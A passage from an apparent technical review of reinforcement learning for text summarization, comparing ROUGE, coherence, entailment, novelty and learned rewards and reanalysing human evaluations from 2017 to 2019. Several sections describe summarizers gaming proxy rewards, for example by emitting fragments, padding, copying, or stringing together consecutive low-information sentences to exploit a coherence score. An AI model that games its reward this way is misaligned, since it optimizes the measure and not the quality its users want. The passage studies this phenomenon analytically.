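| Weight of the likelihood loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
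|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps on 1,000 articles | 40.30 | 39.47 | 39.79 | 40.44 | 40.98 |
| 12,000 steps on the full training set | 3.50 | 15.37 | 24.36 | 29.17 | 35.56 |

In the short runs, the weight on likelihood training hardly mattered. In the long runs, lowering it reduced the score sharply, and at 0.1 the summaries shared almost no words with the references. A weight of 0.9 worked best for the long runs on eight of the nine datasets.

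Here the ROUGE score itself collapsed, which suggests that training had become unstable. In 2017, by contrast, the score went up as the prose got worse. Basic REINFORCE has no greedy baseline. Each update also used only one article, compared with 50 for Paulus and colleagues, and the learning rate was five times theirs. With modified algorithms and the same likelihood weight of 0.9, Parnell and colleagues reached a ROUGE-1 of about 40.9 on the test set, slightly above the 40.58 of their likelihood-only model. The right weight therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training procedure.

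The sweep used one training run per setting and no human ratings. Its smallest likelihood weight was more than 60 times the 0.0016 used in 2017. None of these groups published readability ratings for the same model and reward at more than one weight, so nobody knows how much likelihood training it takes to keep a ROUGE-trained summarizer readable.

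## 2018: other ways of using ROUGE rewards without damaging the sentences

The mixed objective uses the ROUGE reward to train how a network writes and relies on likelihood training to limit the damage. In 2018, several groups used the reward only to train the choice of sentences from the article, so it could not damage their grammar. Others still rewarded the wording but added rewards for qualities that ROUGE does not measure.

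### Training the selector and freezing the rewriter

In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Yen-Chun Chen and Mohit Bansal split summarization between two networks. An extractor picks sentences from the article one at a time, and a rewriter shortens and rephrases each one separately. Chen and Bansal first trained both networks with maximum likelihood. CNN/Daily Mail does not label which article sentence each reference sentence came from, so they paired each reference sentence with the article sentence that had the highest ROUGE-L recall against it. The extractor learned to pick these article sentences, and the rewriter learned to rewrite them as the paired reference sentences.

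Reinforcement learning then changes only the extractor. When it picks sentence $d_t$ at step $t$, the frozen rewriter produces $g(d_t)$, and software compares the result with $s_t$, the $t$-th of the reference's $n$ sentences:

$$r_t = \begin{cases}\text{ROUGE-L}\big(g(d_t),\,s_t\big) & \text{if } t\le n\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } t>n\end{cases}$$

The extractor can also stop at any step, and its reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary against the whole reference. Another network predicts the total reward, and this prediction is the baseline.

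This scheme reduces the reward for padding. Training discounts each reward by 5% for every step of delay, so adding another sentence increases the discounted reward only if it raises the final ROUGE-1 score by more than about 5%. In the earlier example of a 50-word summary that scores 40.0, a further 12-word sentence would need about 3.6 new matches to do this, though 2.4 would keep the score level. The extractor also has to take whole sentences, so it can't raise its score with fragments, as a network that writes word by word can by using only the four most likely words of a sentence.

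These are the scores on the original text of CNN/Daily Mail:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| First three sentences, rewritten | 37.37 | 15.59 | 34.82 |
| Extractor and rewriter, likelihood only | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 |
| The same, extractor trained on ROUGE | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 |
| The same, with reranking | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 |
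| Extractor trained on ROUGE, no rewriter | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score by about a point and a half. In the 2017 model trained only on ROUGE, ROUGE-2 rose only a third as much as ROUGE-1. The more even gain here would be expected if the extra matches came in whole sentences. But part of the gain made up for a weak starting point, since a simpler extractor with the same rewriter reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.30 without reinforcement learning.

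The rewriter keeps up to five versions of each sentence, and the reranking step removes repetition between sentences by picking the combination with the fewest repeated word pairs.

Chen and Bansal also tried training the rewriter on ROUGE in preliminary experiments, but this did not improve the scores, so freezing the rewriter apparently did not lower them. They suspect that rewarding each sentence separately made the sentences overlap more.

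For each of 100 articles, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the reranked system's summary with one from the copying network of See and colleagues. They preferred the new system for readability 133 times and the older one 128 times, with 39 ties. For relevance, the count was 137 to 120, with 43 ties. If readers had no preference and each judgment were independent, a readability margin of five votes or more would occur about 80% of the time, and a relevance margin of 17 or more about a third of the time. The paper presents its system as better on both, but the votes show only that it was about as good.

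That is still better than in 2017, when training on ROUGE alone lowered readability by more than two points out of ten. The workers did not compare the system with its own likelihood-only version, so their votes don't measure the effect of the reward alone. But reinforcement learning did not change the rewriter, so it is unlikely to have seriously damaged individual sentences.

The frozen rewriter also made mistakes. In one article, lifeboat crews rescued the Oxford women's rowing team from the Thames, took the rowers to Putney, and returned their sunken boat to Oxford's base. The rewriter produced "the rowers were returned to oxford's base", which is fluent but false. Reranking happened to replace it with a correct sentence about the boat.

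### Selecting whole sentences

The rewriter lowered the ROUGE score (last row of the table). Two other 2018 systems had no rewriter and used reinforcement learning only to choose sentences. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) trained one of them, Refresh, to score every sentence in an article. Its summary is the three highest-scoring sentences for a CNN article, or the four highest-scoring for a Daily Mail article.

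Earlier extractive networks learned from labels that marked one selection of sentences as correct. Narayan and colleagues object that many selections are nearly as good. In a CNN story about the Chikungunya virus, the best selection averages 59.3 across ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, but 15 others average at least 50. A network trained only on the best selection learns to reject sentences that appear in the others.

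Refresh therefore trains on several selections per article. The 5 highest-scoring selections for each CNN article, or the 15 highest-scoring for each Daily Mail article, are found before training. Each update draws one of them and raises its probability in proportion to its average ROUGE score. Because the samples come from this fixed list and not from the network's own choices, the method is close to likelihood training with several right answers.

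Refresh scored 40.0, 18.2 and 36.6 on the three ROUGE measures, half a point or less above the opening sentences of the articles in the same paper. Human readers saw a much larger difference. Five participants each ranked four summaries of 20 articles, considering informativeness and fluency together:

| Summary | Ranked first | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 39% | not tested |
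| Refresh | 35% | 66% |
| Copying network of 2017 | 14% | 29% |
| Opening sentences | 11% | 36% |

The last column comes from a second test, in which people read only a summary and answered questions about the story. Refresh's lead over the other two systems was statistically significant in both tests, and its rankings did not differ significantly from those of the human-written references. But twenty articles is a small sample, and Narayan and colleagues wrote the 71 questions from the reference summaries, the same summaries used to compute the ROUGE reward. The combined ranking doesn't show how much of Refresh's success was due to readability.

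Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *BanditSum*, let the network sample its own selections. The name refers to the contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each round consists of one choice and one reward. The network gives each sentence $k$ of the article an affinity $a_k$ between 0 and 1, then draws three sentences without replacement. Apart from a small chance of a purely random pick, the probability of drawing sentences $i_1, i_2, i_3$ in that order is

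$$p(i_1,i_2,i_3)=\prod_{j=1}^{3}\frac{a_{i_j}}{\sum_k a_k-\sum_{m<j}a_{i_m}}$$

If an article has four sentences with affinities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the network draws the first three in order with probability 0.8/2.0 × 0.6/1.2 × 0.4/0.6, or about 13%. Each update uses 20 such draws from one article. The reward is the average of the three ROUGE scores, with a self-critical baseline.

BanditSum needed no likelihood training, though MIXER could not learn without it, because BanditSum chooses among far fewer outputs and they are better from the start. An article of 39 sentences, the average in CNN/Daily Mail, allows 54,834 ordered choices of three sentences, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word texts. Even randomly chosen sentences score well above 20 on ROUGE-1, so BanditSum has useful choices to reinforce from the first update.

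The system reached 41.5, 18.7 and 37.6, compared with 40.0, 17.5 and 36.2 for the first three sentences. Volunteers preferred its summaries to those of SummaRuNNer, the extractive network trained on likelihood, in roughly two thirds of 57 comparisons. They found them less redundant but slightly worse at covering the content. Against Refresh, in only 20 comparisons, the average overall ranks were 1.50 and 1.53, with 1 the best. Dong and colleagues count this as a win, but it is a tie. (Other researchers collected new ratings of Refresh and of Chen and Bansal's system in 2019.)

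### Coherence between sentences

Dong and colleagues did not ask the volunteers whether the sentences fitted together, and they left a reward for coherence to future work. A sentence that is clear in the article may be unclear without the one before it if it begins with "But" or "That's why", or uses "he" for someone just named.

The best count of such problems is in *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022). People checked 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems, including Refresh, BanditSum and Chen and Bansal's extractor, produced from CNN/Daily Mail articles. About 30% had at least one problem. In 15.4% of the summaries, a pronoun or a phrase such as "that" had no clear referent, and in 10.7% a sentence lacked the context it needed. One system trained with reinforcement learning began its summary of a story about Mount Everest with "But they do leave their trash."

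Two of the 16 systems were oracles, programs that use the reference to pick the text with the highest ROUGE score. They had the most problems, while the first three sentences of the article had the fewest. One oracle, which picks parts of sentences, joined two of them in a way that suggested more than 200 climbers had died cleaning up trash on Everest, when they had died trying to climb it. Real summarizers don't have access to the reference, but the oracles show what kind of text a reward based on ROUGE alone favors, and it is less coherent than the article's opening.

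Wu and Hu (2018), in *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried to put coherence into the reward. They trained a separate network to give any pair of sentences a coherence score $C$ between −1 and 1. Each training example consisted of a sentence $a$, the sentence $b^+$ that followed it in the article, and another sentence $b^-$ from nearby. The loss was

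$$\max\big(0,\;1+C(a,b^-)-C(a,b^+)\big)$$

which is zero only if the true next sentence scores at least 1 higher than the other. On test articles the network preferred the true next sentence 71.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

They then trained an extractive summarizer on a weighted sum of the three ROUGE scores plus $\lambda$ times the total coherence of neighbouring sentences in the summary. The result depended heavily on $\lambda$. At 1.0 or 0.1, the summarizer copied runs of consecutive sentences that contained little information. The coherence network had learned to recognize sentences that were next to each other in the article, so these runs scored well. At 0.005, the ROUGE reward dominated and the coherence score fell to about zero. Wu and Hu settled on 0.01.

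| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 37.75 | 17.04 | 33.92 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.25 | 18.87 | 37.75 |
| ROUGE and coherence rewards | 40.95 | 18.63 | 37.41 |

Adding the coherence reward lowered ROUGE scores by about 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Three volunteers compared summaries of 50 articles from the system trained with only the ROUGE reward and the system trained with both rewards, with ties allowed. They judged the first system's summary less coherent in about 33% of comparisons and the second's less coherent in about 9%. The second system also did better on overall quality and slightly better on informativeness, despite its lower ROUGE scores.

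In the paper's example, the summarizer trained on ROUGE opens with "That's according to one researcher who travelled to the country", so the reader doesn't know what the researcher claimed or which country it was. The other version starts with the preceding sentence, about the earthquake in Nepal. The experiment is small, but it compares two versions of one system that differ only in the reward, which few of the human evaluations in this literature do.

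### Rewards for important words and for entailment

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, returned to rewarding an abstractive network for its own wording. They started from a copying network like See and colleagues', used the mixed loss to protect readability, and designed two new rewards.

The first, ROUGESal, is ROUGE-L with a weight for each word, so a matching name can count for more than a matching "the". The weights come from a network trained on a reading test to predict which words of a sentence people had marked as the answer to a question. Its accuracy was only 16.87%.

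Weighting the words does not remove the incentive to write fragments. Let $M$, $C$ and $R$ be the total weights of the matching words, the candidate and the reference, so that $F_1 = 2M/(C+R)$. Adding a word of weight $\eta$ with probability $p$ of matching raises the expected score if

$$\frac{M+p\eta}{C+R+\eta}>\frac{M}{C+R},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>\frac{M}{C+R}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

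The weight cancels out, so the threshold is the same as for ordinary ROUGE. A stray "the" now has little effect on the score whether or not it matches, and a string of names without a verb can earn a higher reward than before.

The second reward uses a classifier that estimates whether one text follows logically from another, a relation called entailment. The reward is the average probability that each sentence of the summary follows from the reference, multiplied by the summary's length relative to the reference. Without that factor, very short sentences would score misleadingly well. The classifier compares the summary with the reference because comparing it with the whole article worked less well. As a result, a summary earns little for a true statement that the reference leaves out.

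To combine two rewards, Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between them from one batch of articles to the next, which avoids having to choose weights.

| Training | CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | DUC-2002: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 39.41 / 17.33 / 36.07 | 35.50 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.99 / 17.72 / 36.66 | 35.97 |
| ROUGESal reward | 40.36 / 17.97 / 37.00 | not reported |
| ROUGESal and entailment | 40.43 / 18.00 / 37.10 | 38.95 |

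The network trained on ROUGESal scored higher on ordinary ROUGE than the one trained on ROUGE-L itself. Combining ROUGESal with the entailment reward gave the largest gain on DUC-2002, an older set of news articles that the networks had not trained on. Since the entailment reward grows with summary length, length may account for some of that gain.

The paper has no human ratings, so there is no evidence on whether the sentences in its summaries became easier or harder to read. It reports that training on ROUGESal raised the summaries' saliency and that training on entailment raised their entailment scores, but it measured both improvements with the same networks that supplied the rewards. The dataset was built from fill-in-the-blank questions, and a more independent test counted how many of the deleted names appeared in the summaries. The share rose from 59.4% with likelihood training to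 60.7% with the ROUGE-L reward and 64.7% with ROUGESal, so the weighting did bring in more of the important names.

### Copying and the reward for new wording

A summarizer can also keep its sentences grammatical by copying them from the article, which tends to raise its ROUGE score. About nine in ten words in the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries come from the article, so a network that copies is choosing among a few hundred words that include most of the reference's. A network that paraphrases has to match the journalist's wording.

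The usual measure of copying is the novel n-gram rate, the share of a summary's word sequences that do not occur in the article. Chen and Bansal report these rates:

| Summaries | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network of See and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| Chen and Bansal, with reranking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| References | 10.8% | 47.5% | 68.2% | 78.2% |

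In the summaries from Chen and Bansal's system, 31.6% of four-word sequences are new, more than three times the copying network's share, but hardly any of the words are. Leaving one word out of the middle of a copied sentence creates three new four-word sequences, so most of the new sequences come from shortening. The human-written references both shorten and reword the article.

The copying network was trained on likelihood alone, so a ROUGE reward can't explain its 9.7%. By the end of training, when the network received the correct previous words of the reference, its switch gave generation an average weight of 0.53. The average was 0.17 when the network had to rely on its own previous words. See and colleagues think the lack of word-by-word guidance explains the difference.

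Chakraborty, Li and Chakraborty (2020), in *A More Abstractive Summarization Model*, suggest that copying is also easier to learn, because the network spreads its attention over only 400 article words but its vocabulary probabilities over 50,000. They penalized the model for relying on copying when the next reference word was in the vocabulary. This closed more than half the gap between the model's summaries and the references in their use of new words and word pairs. With less copying, however, ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 35.67, even without reinforcement learning.

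Comparing networks before and after ROUGE training best shows what it adds to this. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2018) provides two such comparisons, and Pasunuru and Bansal provide a third. Each cell gives the rate of novel four-word sequences, with ROUGE-1 in brackets. All the reinforcement-trained networks used the mixed loss.

| Network | Likelihood only | With ROUGE reward | With ROUGE and novelty rewards |
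|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | 33.5% (39.21) | 32.5% (41.02) | 50.6% (40.61) |
| The same, with a separate language model | 33.6% (39.43) | 26.3% (41.06) | 46.9% (40.72) |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | 8.8% (39.41) | 10.2% (39.99) | not tested |

ROUGE training slightly reduced new wording in the first network, clearly reduced it in the second, and slightly increased it in the third. The third result is weaker evidence about long training on ROUGE, because Pasunuru and Bansal used only 5,000 articles for reinforcement learning and their score rose much less.

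The differences between the networks before any ROUGE training are larger than most of these changes. Kryściński and colleagues had trained their switch to copy only names, numbers and words outside the vocabulary, which probably explains much of their higher starting rate. They also used the anonymized text, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Most of the copying in these systems therefore came from the network's design and likelihood training, and the ROUGE reward did little to reduce it.

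To counter this, Kryściński and colleagues added novelty to the reward, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for ROUGE-L. They measured novelty as the share of the summary's distinct three-word sequences that did not occur in the article, multiplied by the summary's length relative to the reference. In the network without the language model, this raised the rate of new four-word sequences by 18 points compared with the ROUGE reward alone. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.4 points and ROUGE-2 by 0.8, but ROUGE-L, which was still part of the reward, fell by less than 0.1. Across saved versions of every type of model they trained, higher novelty went with lower ROUGE.

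Like ROUGE, the novelty measure can rise without the writing improving. Kryściński and colleagues showed this by inserting random words into finished summaries, which raised every novelty rate. Their reward produced mostly new combinations of words already in the article. In the final system, which includes the language model, only about 3.5% of single words were new, compared with 14.4% in the references. In one of its summaries, a wounded police officer "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital".

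Five people rated summaries of 100 articles from the final system and two others. The final system averaged 6.35 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the copying network of See and colleagues and 6.79 for a system trained against a network that classifies summaries as machine-written or human-written. The 95% margins are just under ±0.2, so the gap of about 0.4 is probably real, but it is much smaller than the drop of more than two points in 2017. Nobody rated the same network without the novelty reward, so it isn't clear how much of the gap that reward caused. A system that copies more also has an advantage in such a test, because many of its sentences were written by journalists.

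## 2018 to 2019: what human judges said about the ROUGE gains

In most human evaluations described so far, the people who built a system also chose what to compare it with and what to ask the raters. In 2018 and 2019, researchers collected new ratings of several of the same systems and compared ROUGE with other training rewards. In many of these comparisons, summaries with higher ROUGE scores got lower human ratings.

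### Ratings of language quality

Chaganty and colleagues at Stanford wanted to make human evaluation cheaper. They used 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles with five summaries each. Two summaries came from networks built by See and colleagues (a plain encoder-decoder and the copying network), two came from the likelihood-only and mixed models of 2017, and the fifth was the reference. They did not include the ROUGE-only model.

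Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk graded each summary for fluency, lack of redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale. They saw the summary but not the article, because the study assessed only the language. Workers who found fault with a summary also had to edit it until it read as well as possible, and the amount of editing served as another measure. Chaganty and colleagues had planned to ask about focus, coherence and unclear references too, but workers couldn't reliably spot these problems in texts this short.

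The mixed objective did not make every summary readable. One of the mixed model's summaries, about the television series *Mad Men*, begins "'This's "Mad Men" is the end of a series of an era'", and the workers rewrote almost all of it. The paper gives no average grades for the four systems, so it does not show whether readers preferred the mixed model to the likelihood-only one.

A poster by Chaganty and colleagues shows, for each system, how well automatic scores predicted the amount of editing. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no prediction. The second score compares vectors that represent the meaning of the summary and the reference.

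| Score | Encoder-decoder | Copying network | Likelihood-only | Mixed | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Sentence vectors | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

ROUGE-2 predicted how much editing a summary needed better across all the systems' summaries combined than within any single system, probably because the systems that wrote worse summaries also scored lower. Within a single system, it barely helped identify which summaries needed less editing.

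A weak correlation also saves little money. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the automatic score and true quality, and $\gamma$ is the variance due to disagreement between raters divided by the variance in true quality, the best method of combining the score with human grades reduces the number of grades needed by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\rho^2+\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

For overall quality, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so a score with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of human grades needed from 1,000 to about 955. Chaganty and colleagues needed 7% to 13% fewer human grades in their own tests on summaries and answers to questions.

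They also argue that a system's ROUGE score can rise without its human ratings improving, and vice versa. Their evidence comes from question answering, not summarization. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 304 scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L (on a scale of 0 to 1), and 285 of those were correct. But 815 of the 1,151 lower-scoring answers were also correct. For example, a good definition of onomatopoeia scored 0.23 because the reference worded it differently. A system could raise its score considerably by rewording such answers to match the references, without answering any more questions correctly.

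### How often ROUGE picks a good summary

Böhm and colleagues reused the grades for all 2,500 summaries to test whether ROUGE makes a good reward. The rank correlation with the overall grade was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

They write that five workers graded each summary, but Chaganty and colleagues report two or three. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because five grades for each of 2,500 summaries would make 12,500, and the whole Stanford study, including the question answering, collected only about 10,000 judgments.

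With so few raters, some of the disagreement with ROUGE comes from noise in the grades. Since $\gamma$ was about 1, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only about 0.82 with the average of two grades, or 0.87 with the average of three. Correcting for this raises ROUGE's correlation to between 0.3 and 0.4, which is still weak.

Böhm and colleagues also checked how well ROUGE finds the best summaries. They called a summary good if it was one of the top two of the five summaries for its article and its average grade was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 39% to 41% of the summaries that ROUGE picked as good met this standard. Böhm and colleagues conclude that training on ROUGE can hardly lead a system to high-quality summaries.

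ROUGE found 43% to 44% of the good summaries. If it picked two per article, these figures imply that about 37% of all the summaries were good, so random picks would have been right about 37% of the time, and ROUGE was barely better. It may be better at identifying bad summaries than at telling the best from the mediocre, since the summaries that people graded highest had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower grades.

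These results concern only language. The workers had never seen the articles, so they could give the top grade to a fluent summary that missed the point. If ROUGE gave that summary a low score, Böhm and colleagues would count this against ROUGE, even though the summary deserved it. The correlation is therefore good evidence that ROUGE is a poor guide to readability, but not that it is a poor guide to relevance. The figures are also uncertain because a fifth of the 2,500 summaries are the references themselves, which match themselves perfectly, and the paper doesn't explain how Böhm and colleagues handled them when computing ROUGE scores.

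### New ratings of two ROUGE-trained systems

Böhm and colleagues then used the grades to train a replacement for ROUGE. The pretrained language model BERT turns the article and a summary into vectors, and a small network turns these into a score $r$. For two summaries $i$ and $j$ of one article, the predicted probability that raters prefer $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

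so a lead of one point means a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the small network to make the raters' actual preferences more probable. On summaries held back from training, the learned score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the grades, and 56% of its picks were good. It needs no reference summary.

This score was the reward for NeuralTD, an extractive system that trains afresh on each article it summarizes. Five people then rated summaries of 30 articles from NeuralTD and from two systems trained on ROUGE in 2018, Refresh and Chen and Bansal's system without its rewriter. They rated the summaries from 1 to 3 for informativeness and conciseness.

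| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Average tokens | Average rating | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | learned from grades | 39.6 / 18.1 / 36.5 | 85.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 / 18.2 / 36.6 | 83.4 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| Chen and Bansal, no rewriter | ROUGE | 41.5 / 18.7 / 37.8 | 94.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

(The last column adds up to more than 100% because of ties.) The human ratings rank the three systems in the opposite order from ROUGE, and the differences between the average ratings are statistically significant.

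Refresh also trained on ROUGE and did much better than Chen and Bansal's system, so we can't conclude that the ROUGE reward caused that system's low rating. We also can't attribute NeuralTD's lead to its learned reward alone, because it used a different training method and received a bonus for every sentence it took from the first three of the article. The bonus may partly explain how it picked out what matters in a story, which the reward could hardly learn from raters who saw no articles.

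Böhm and colleagues attribute the high ROUGE score of Chen and Bansal's system to its longer summaries, and part of its low rating to redundancy. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, and these averaged a rating of 1.2. The other two systems never repeated a sentence. But if 1.66 is the average for all 30 summaries, the remaining 26 averaged about 1.73, still more than half a point below Refresh, so repeated sentences explain little of the gap. The extra length may have lowered the system's rating more, as the raters were told to consider conciseness.

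A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the reward. Böhm and colleagues restored the rewriter and trained Chen and Bansal's extractor on the learned reward instead of ROUGE, leaving the rewriter as it was. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles, this time also considering grammar and faithfulness to the article:

| Reward for the extractor | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Average rating | Rated higher |
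|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 / 17.8 / 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from grades | 39.2 / 17.4 / 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The version trained on ROUGE scored higher on all three ROUGE measures, but readers clearly preferred the other version. Six of its 20 summaries had redundant sentences, compared with two for the other version. If redundancy lowers a summary's rating by about half a point, as it did in the extractive test, the extra redundancy accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 0.45-point difference in ratings.

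The version with the learned reward also had to stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. Böhm and colleagues chose this limit because the original system's summaries were about that long on average, but applying it required the length of each reference, which a summarizer wouldn't normally have. The limit may have prevented some overlong summaries.

Both versions also made factual errors that no reward for the extractor could fix. In an article about a boxing match, Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout and his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, promised to be on time. The rewriter wrote that Mayweather made the promise.

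### Why the 2018 evaluation looked better

Chen and Bansal's own evaluation was more favourable but doesn't contradict these ratings. Their raters found the system about as good as the copying network of See and colleagues. Refresh had easily beaten that same network in a separate evaluation, so Chen and Bansal's system would be expected to lose to Refresh, as it did in 2019.

Judges also answered different questions in the two years. In 2018, workers compared two summaries and picked the more readable one and the more relevant one, and avoiding repetition was only one part of the definition of relevance. In 2019, people gave each summary a single rating that was supposed to take conciseness into account. The extractive version in the larger 2019 test also lacked the reranking step that Chen and Bansal had used to reduce repetition, because that step chooses between alternative rewritings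 and the extractive version does no rewriting.

The 2018 evaluation used 100 articles, and the 2019 tests used 30 and 20. The differences in the 2019 tests were large enough to be statistically significant despite the smaller samples. But 20 articles are too few to estimate how often a system repeats itself. The ratings of 1.66 and 1.75 also can't be compared to judge whether the rewriter helped, because they came from different raters with different instructions.

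### Rewards based on questions and word vectors

Scialom and colleagues tested another reward on a network that writes its own sentences instead of choosing them from the article. Their software blanks out names in the article to make questions, and a question-answering network predicts the missing names from the summary alone. The reward combines ROUGE-L with how closely the answers match the missing names and how much probability the network gives to the correct answers. One version weighted the three parts equally, and the other used weights from a regression on the 2017 human ratings.

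Scialom and colleagues included both versions in the evaluation that found their ROUGE-trained summaries nearly unreadable:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
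| Reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

With the ROUGE-L reward, relevance fell by only 0.34 points, surprisingly little compared with the loss of readability. In the 2017 ratings, the ROUGE-only model lost less readability (2.58 points) but more relevance (0.82). Perhaps the network trained by Scialom and colleagues found more of the important content, and the raters gave it credit for that despite the prose. They may also have kept the two grades further apart than the 2017 raters, whose grades for readability and relevance had a rank correlation of 0.77.

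Both question-based rewards improved relevance over likelihood training, but neither improved readability. The fitted weights gave ROUGE-L only 0.38 times the weight of the probability of the correct answers, and readability was a point higher than with equal weights. Scialom and colleagues think readability was higher because ROUGE made up less of the reward. That fits the rest of the table, though extra likelihood training may also have helped preserve readability in the models trained with question-based rewards.

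Li and colleagues replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which gives credit for words of similar meaning. On 500 items, judges saw the article and compared a summary from a model trained on ROUGE-L and likelihood with one from a model trained on BERTScore, either alone or with likelihood. Each cell gives the percentage of judgments for the BERTScore model, for the ROUGE model, and for a tie:

| BERTScore model | More fluent | More relevant |
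|---|---|---|
| Gigaword headlines, with likelihood | 40.2 / 19.6 / 40.2 | 31.0 / 25.2 / 43.8 |
| Gigaword headlines, alone | 45.4 / 28.8 / 25.8 | 45.4 / 27.2 / 27.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, with likelihood | 55.8 / 28.5 / 15.6 | 51.1 / 34.1 / 14.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, alone | 54.0 / 31.7 / 14.3 | 48.7 / 38.5 / 12.8 |

The ROUGE model lost every comparison, even though its ROUGE-L score on CNN/Daily Mail (33.07) was about two points higher than those of its two competitors (31.28 with likelihood and 30.96 without).

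Repetition partly explains the CNN/Daily Mail result. The ROUGE model repeated itself heavily, and Li and colleagues did not use trigram blocking. Blocking might have made the gap in fluency much smaller. Repetition can't explain the result on headlines, because the model trained on BERTScore and likelihood repeated more words than the ROUGE model, yet judges found it more fluent twice as often as they found it less fluent.

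The experiment is good evidence that BERTScore was a better reward than ROUGE for this network. But the judges never saw summaries from a model trained only on likelihood, so the experiment can't show whether training on ROUGE made the network's writing worse.

### An audit of 13 systems

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, collected the output of 13 summarizers from their developers. Ten were abstractive, including the copying network and the systems by Chen and Bansal and by Pasunuru and Bansal. The three extractive ones included BanditSum and the system by Wu and Hu. For 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, five judges graded each summary for relevance, factual consistency with the article, fluency and coherence.

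The table gives the range of correlations between the three ROUGE scores and the four grades. The rank correlation is Kendall's, which is the share of pairs that ROUGE and the judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Systems | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Abstractive | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
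| Extractive | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.42 to 0.49 |

These judges graded content as well as language, so the audit fills the main gap in the Stanford ratings. ROUGE predicted relevance no better than it predicted fluency. For all 13 systems, its linear correlation with relevance was between 0.03 and 0.07.

One explanation for such results is that each article has only one reference, so ROUGE penalizes good summaries that differ from it. Kryściński and colleagues tested this by having people write more summaries of the same articles. Using ten references instead of one did not improve the linear correlation between ROUGE-1 and relevance, which went from 0.07 to 0.05.

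The extra references may have added disagreement about what to include. In another part of the study, five people marked the important sentences in articles that averaged about 17 sentences. At least three of the five marked the same sentence only 0.63 times per article on average. When everyone first received the same three questions to answer, the average rose to 1.39. People who have no particular reader in mind don't agree on what a summary should contain, and their disagreement affects any score based on overlap with their summaries.

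The 13 systems were also hard to tell apart, with ROUGE-1 scores ranging only from 39.5 to 41.6. A test that included very bad summaries, such as those of the ROUGE-only model, might have produced different correlations, though not necessarily higher ones.

Kryściński and colleagues also checked 200 summaries from abstractive systems and found factual errors in 60. In one article, a teacher named Brady Olson stopped a 16-year-old who had opened fire at a school. In the summary, Olson was the one who opened fire. Such an error barely affects ROUGE, since the name and the phrase may both match the reference. Human evaluations at the time usually asked only about relevance and fluency, so they might have missed it too.

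### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

Defenders of ROUGE can reply that it was designed to compare systems, not single summaries. Böhm and colleagues accept that it does this reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles. In the evaluations of 2005 to 2007, it correlated with human grades of whole systems at between 0.83 and 0.94.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that differences between systems make up 20% of the variance in ROUGE scores and 20% of the variance in human grades, that ROUGE gets these differences exactly right, and that everything else in the two scores is unrelated. The correlation over single summaries is then only 0.20. But averaging over 500 articles shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of 500, and the correlation between the systems' averages becomes

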